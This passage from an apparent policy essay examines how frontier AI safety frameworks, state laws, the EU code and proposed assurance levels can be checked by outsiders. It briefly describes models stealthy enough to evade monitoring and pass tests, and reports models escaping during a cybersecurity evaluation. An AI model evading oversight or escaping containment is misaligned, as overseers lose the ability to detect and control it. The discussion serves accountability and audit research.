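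The decision about whether a model has become dangerous is no easier to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Outsiders who see only part of the evidence cannot show that the judgement was wrong. For loss of control, the top risk tier includes models so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" their evasion of human control. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a model is below this tier, because a model in the tier could produce one too.

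The framework is more precise about biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Researchers could test this by giving harmless substitute tasks to two groups, one with the model and one with only tools from 2021. Because the date is fixed, a model cannot drop a tier just because its competitors have caught up, whereas a jailbreak's severity can fall for that reason on Anthropic's scale.

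OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is better evidence of a working review than a series of approvals would be, since shelving a model is expensive. But outsiders cannot tell from the decision what standard the model failed to meet. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, one of OpenAI's main safety policies, the company's leadership can also reject its safety advisers' recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

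### What the laws require

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of the law known as SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. They have to describe, among other things, how they set capability thresholds and reduce the risks. The law does not specify where to set the thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. New York has created an office that oversees the law and can write further rules.

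The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Framework and transparency reports | Same as California | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks |
| Adherence | A legal duty | A legal duty | A commitment by companies that sign |
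| Outside evaluation | Company discloses any that took place | Company discloses how far outsiders were involved | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The American laws allow a company to have no outside evaluation, provided it says so. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's transparency reports must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". The EU code requires outside evaluation, but it excuses companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator or whose model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

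The fines differ even more. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €300 million. In California, section 22757.15 sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the New York figures. If delaying a new model by a month costs a company $50 million, it will not wait to avoid a $1 million fine, though it might wait to avoid bad publicity or the loss of government customers.

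California also lets companies redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Regulators see some information that the public does not, because large developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

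SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but DLA Piper (2025) points out an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This seems fair, since a law that punished every honest mistake would encourage companies to publish as little as possible. But it also means the ban offers little protection against a mistake like the missing filter, because a company that reasonably believed its filters covered everyone could say so without breaking the law.

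### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for its recent models shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. Both sides can cite OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI states there that this document, not the Preparedness Framework it had used to assess the models, is the one that counts under California law. But it also writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that it never promised a tier for every model.

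The Midas Project cannot take the question to court, because only California's Attorney General can sue. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The facts should be easy to establish, because OpenAI promises to document why it considers each model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. An investigator could ask for these documents and check their dates.

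Publishing the conditions would be more useful than publishing a tier, because outsiders could watch for the events the conditions describe. These conditions correspond to the last column of the invented safety case.

### AI Assurance Levels

An investigator who reads a company's documents still depends on what the company wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor's conclusion depends on the company's own statements.

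| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company about a particular system | The system has certain properties, if the information is right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company as a whole | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its statements |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks, with fewer assumptions | How well the company manages its risks, with still less reliance on its statements |
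| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so they call for research and pilot projects.

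An auditor might need evidence such as the model's internal workings, training records, compute usage figures, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. In the case of the missing filter, an auditor at AAL-1 might accept the company's statement that its classifiers were running. An auditor at AAL-2 would be more likely to ask for traffic records and find that some conversations had bypassed the classifiers.

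The levels help readers judge how much to discount an audit's conclusion. "Auditors found no serious problems" means little unless readers know whether the auditors could have found one. But the levels describe the auditor's access, not how well the auditor used it, and an incompetent auditor with complete access may miss more than a good one working from outside.

Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would get more work if audits became common. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though the people who know most about evaluating AI are likely to work for them.

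### Scorecards, compliance reviews and licensed verifiers

Public scorecards can be produced without special access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies from A+ to F in six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five domains, partly because of its transparency and comparatively established safety framework. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of evaluations.

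The index also includes a company survey with 34 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release, and three on the use of models inside the company. A scorecard like this mainly assesses companies' documents and what they report about their own conduct. It can shame a company into publishing a missing policy, but readers can learn little from it about whether the safeguards work. The index came out in July, the same month OpenAI's models escaped during one of the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the filter that had been off for contractors. Neither event makes the grades wrong, because a company can have better policies than its competitors and still fail to carry one out.

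A third-party compliance review takes the company's rules as given and checks records to see whether staff followed them. OpenAI already has such reviews for information security, known as SOC 2 Type II, in which outside accountants check whether a company's controls operated as described over a period of months. A similar review of a safety framework could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's tiers, but it would not show whether the rules were any good. Staff could follow every rule for isolating a model and still lose control of it if the rules overlooked a route to the internet.

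Licensed verifiers would make outside checks more formal. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, proposed them at the national level, but it had not become law by early December 2026. OpenAI supports two California bills on related subjects, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A licence would help show that a verifier is competent and independent. The verifier would check whether the company follows its own framework if that is the standard, but would have to attack the safeguards if the law sets a minimum level of protection they must reach.

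FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards directly tests whether safeguards work, at least against known jailbreaks, and does not assess what the company has written. An audit could in principle cover more, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims, compare their practice with their policies, and judge both against the best in the industry.

### Objections to outside audits

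A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standardising audit contracts, and imposing a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a nonprofit body, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help, but the company would still be paying its auditor.

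A stronger remedy could borrow from New York's law, under which large developers will have to pay assessments that cover the cost of running the new office. A regulator could use a similar charge to hire auditors itself, so that companies paid for audits but did not choose the auditors. The law would also have to give those auditors a right of access, which METR lacks.

Expertise is also scarce. METR's review of one section of one Anthropic report took at least 27 person-weeks. If five companies each needed two such reviews every quarter, the work would occupy about two dozen people full time. That is a small number compared with the accounting profession, but AI companies also want to hire many of the people who could do this work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and that an accreditation programme recognise specialists, so that no single organisation needs every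 skill. They acknowledge that expanding quickly could still lower the quality of audits.

Companies also object that audits could expose trade secrets or information that attackers could use. Financial auditors and security testers already handle such material under confidentiality agreements, so the risk justifies controlling access but not refusing it. A company could let only a few members of the audit team read its most sensitive documents, and only on its premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise material that a company cannot share, though someone would have to check the summaries, particularly if the company's own model wrote them.

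Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with public trust. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards, and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. If a regulator had received the full text of METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic, it could have asked a second expert whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

The last objection is that audits turn into paperwork. Staff learn which documents the auditor asks for and produce them, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about a classifier might lapse when the developer retrains the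 classifier, and automated checks could detect the change.

Auditors can also avoid the problem by testing safeguards directly rather than relying on paperwork. They could order a halt without warning and time it, or send a harmless test request through a contractor's account to see whether the filter blocks it.
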